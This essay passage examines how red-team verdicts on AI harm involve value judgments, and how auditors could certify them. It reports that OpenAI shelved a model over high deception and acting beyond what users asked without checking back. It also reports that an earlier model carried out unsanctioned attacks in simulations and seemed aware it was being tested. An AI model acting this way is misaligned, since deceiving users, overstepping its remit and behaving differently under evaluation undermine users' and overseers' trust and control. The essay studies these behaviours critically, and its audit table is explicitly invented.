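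The code is stricter about methods. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Experts are better placed than others to judge whether a test was state of the art, but not whether the risk it measured was acceptable.

Two general standards also leave the criterion to the organisation. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Under ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard on how organisations manage AI, each organisation sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Auditors certify companies against the ISO standard, but the certificate covers how a company manages its risks, so a company can deserve it and still have a chatbot that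 most people would call harmful.

The standard behind the AILuminate benchmark is an exception, because MLCommons, the consortium that runs it, applies the same guidelines to every developer's chatbot. This makes developers easier to compare, but anyone who doubts the guidelines has to ask what entitles MLCommons to set them.

One company can also work under two definitions of catastrophic risk at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, overlaps with its older *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor who certified that OpenAI had kept its catastrophic risks low would have to say which definition she had used.

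### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised concerns during testing. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

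Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short of the company's standards. An outsider could in principle confirm this without sharing those standards, just as the auditor could with rule 7, but would need a good deal of information, starting with how OpenAI defines the faults. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model was supposed to carry out more complex tasks with less human assistance, yet one of its faults was that it didn't check back. An assistant has to ask sometimes to be safe but can't ask about every step and still be useful, so an outsider can't tell whether the model fell short without knowing when OpenAI expected it to ask.

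The auditor would also need to know the cutoff. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published in the AI publication *Transformer*, that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones. If the standard was "no worse than the last model", a model that hardly ever deceived anyone could fail because its predecessor did so even less, and one that deceived people constantly could pass because its predecessor was just as bad. If the standard was a fixed rate, either the earlier models had met it or OpenAI had tightened it since releasing them.

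The difference matters because the earlier models also had problems. On the same day, as Jackson notes, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, that model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, although it often seemed to know it was in a simulation. Someone who learned only that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra could not tell how much deception or overreach the company would accept.

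OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of deception in coding and of deception when a search tool is broken, as well as outside tests by the institute and by Apollo Research, a safety lab. To check the verdict on the later model, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI had used the same tests. She would also need the transcripts, the labels, and an estimate of how often the judge made mistakes about each model. She could repeat the tests on a model that OpenAI never released only if OpenAI gave her access to it.

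There may also have been more than one standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that could block a model even from internal use. A model might be good enough for OpenAI's engineers, who can watch it closely, but not for the public.

Finally, the outsider would want to know who decided. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about the risks the framework covers. The company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. If OpenAI handled the Astra decision this way, an auditor could read the recommendation and see whether the leadership followed it.

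With all this, the auditor could certify that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standards, even if she thought those standards too strict or far too lax.

Such a certificate would not answer Jackson's objection. He thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision, but that no private company should make it. Companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market, and OpenAI's rivals may be less careful. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

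This objection is about authority, so better testing by OpenAI wouldn't answer it. OpenAI's staff may well know more about the model than any official, but knowing how often it deceives people doesn't entitle them to decide how much deception everyone else should accept. A government has a better claim to decide that, though it should still explain its reasons to the public. It could also set the limit and leave the testing to others, much as legislators set speed limits without training as driving examiners.

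### Stating the values openly

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an early case for openness about values. They wrote that testing "is never neutral" because it involves deciding what to test, how to measure it and which results count as good. Somebody then compares the results with a baseline such as "safe enough". "Never" is too strong for a single label applied under a clear rule, but it is accurate about the baseline.

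Their most useful proposal for red teams is to distinguish three layers of testing, which they illustrate with misinformation. A team can test whether a system produces falsehoods, whether the people who use it are misled, or whether the falsehoods weaken trust in the news across a society. The second may depend on whether the product clearly marks its text as machine-made. A typical red team tests only the first layer, so if it calls a false story harmful, it is predicting what would happen at the other two. If the team names the layer it tested, readers can see how much of the verdict is prediction.

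Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and call such benchmarks "normative" rather than "descriptive". For example, they write that GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but that people may judge it worse because it can help design weapons, which GPT-2 could not. The contrast is a little misleading, because whether a model can help design a weapon is also a matter of fact, and a value judgment is needed only to count that ability against GPT-5.

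By their count, benchmarks seldom make such judgments explicit. In 166 of the 210, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate, which gives an insult the same weight as a recipe for poison. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those offer a principled justification, drawing on earlier research, industry standards or companies' usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgment or a language model's labels, or state no reason. Even some of the 14 may not have gone far enough, because a usage policy shows where a ranking of harms came from, but the company may have ranked them badly.

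Yu and colleagues recommend explaining severity scales and listing the risks that a benchmark doesn't cover, which only about a third of the 210 benchmarks do. They also point to safety engineering, where people set a target for acceptable risk, such as a maximum probability of dangerous failure. Testers can then check a machine against the target without deciding what the target should be. A red team could likewise test a model against a maximum rate of rule-breaking replies, provided that someone with a good claim to set the maximum does so.

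None of these recommendations gives the people affected a say. A 2025 report on red teaming in the public interest from Data & Society, a New York research institute, considers how people outside the companies can take part in testing and overseeing AI systems. Taking part gives people a chance to object to a criterion before anyone applies it to them, though they may not agree on a better one.

### Could a developer dismiss any verdict it dislikes?

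It is reasonable to worry that if red teams admit that "harmful" involves a value judgment, a developer might dismiss every unwelcome verdict as just an opinion. But this would help the developer less than it seems.

Most of a red team's report still holds even if its verdict is a value judgment. Suppose a red team reports that a chatbot wrote four believable false stories about real banks, and calls them harmful. The developer can reject the word "harmful", but the chatbot still wrote the stories. To dismiss the verdict, the developer has to claim that such stories don't hurt anyone or that the harm is worth tolerating, and savers, bankers and journalists can respond to either claim.

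The answer also applies to favorable verdicts. A developer that dismisses a verdict of "harmful" as opinion can't consistently advertise its chatbot as safe based on the same kind of test. Most developers want to say their products are safe, so they have a reason not to treat all such verdicts as worthless.

Developers find it hardest to dismiss standards they chose themselves. OpenAI's standards for GPT-6.1 Astra presumably contained many value judgments about honesty and overreach, but it still gave up a planned launch because the model failed them. This is only one case, and OpenAI was free to decide otherwise.

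Hiding the value judgment would probably make a red team's verdict easier to dismiss. If the team presents the verdict as pure measurement and a critic then finds a value judgment in it, people may stop trusting the team's counts as well. The critic has to address the team's reason for the judgment if the team has already disclosed both.

A developer can still protect itself by choosing a lenient criterion, or by changing a strict one once the results are in. Dated records make such a change easy to spot, but they don't prevent the lenient choice, so it matters whether anyone besides the developer has the authority to set the criterion. Someone with that authority can hold the developer to a criterion even if the developer considers it just an opinion.

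### An audit record for the fake-news test

The record below covers the earlier example of a team that sent a chatbot 100 requests for fake news and got 90 refusals, 4 believable false stories and 6 jokes. The author designed the layout and invented the details.

| Entry | What the team records | What an auditor can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | All 100 requests and replies, with the date and model version | That the log is complete and the counts are right |
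| Criterion | "A false news story about a real person or organisation that an ordinary reader would believe" | That the judges worked from this wording |
| Source of the criterion | The company's policy staff wrote it a month before the test, after consulting fact-checkers. Their reason was that false stories do damage when people believe them | Who wrote it, when, and whom they consulted, but not that jokes deserve an exemption |
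| Labels | Two people worked separately. One flagged the 4 stories, and the other flagged those and one joke. They agreed on 99 replies (kappa 0.88) | The agreement figures, and whether each label is a fair reading of the criterion |
| Cutoff for a reply | Flag it if it is at least 20 per cent likely to meet the criterion, because the team thinks missing a story is four times as bad as flagging a joke | That 20 per cent follows from the four-to-one ratio, but not that the ratio is right |
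| Result | 4 or 5 per cent, depending on the disputed joke | The arithmetic |
| Limit for release | 3 per cent, which the release committee chose before the test because the previous model had scored 3 per cent | That the committee chose it beforehand, but not that 3 per cent is tolerable |
| Decision | The committee postponed the launch by five votes to two. The red team had no vote | That the vote took place |
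| Not tested | Other languages, repeated attempts, and whether readers would share the stories | That the team didn't test these, along with any other gaps she notices |

People who reject one of the team's value judgments can use the record to work out what follows from their own. Someone who thinks a chatbot should refuse every request for fake news can count the jokes as well, which gives the same 10 per cent as the phrase list.

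Changing the cutoff would also require the probability that each judge gave to each reply. Suppose one judge put the chance that an ordinary reader would believe the disputed joke at 10 per cent, and the other put it at 30 per cent. With a cutoff of 10 per cent, both would have flagged it, and the rate would be 5 per cent.

The disagreement about the joke didn't affect the launch, because 4 and 5 per cent are both over the committee's limit. If the committee had accepted 4 per cent but not 5, the launch would have depended on whether an ordinary reader would get the joke.
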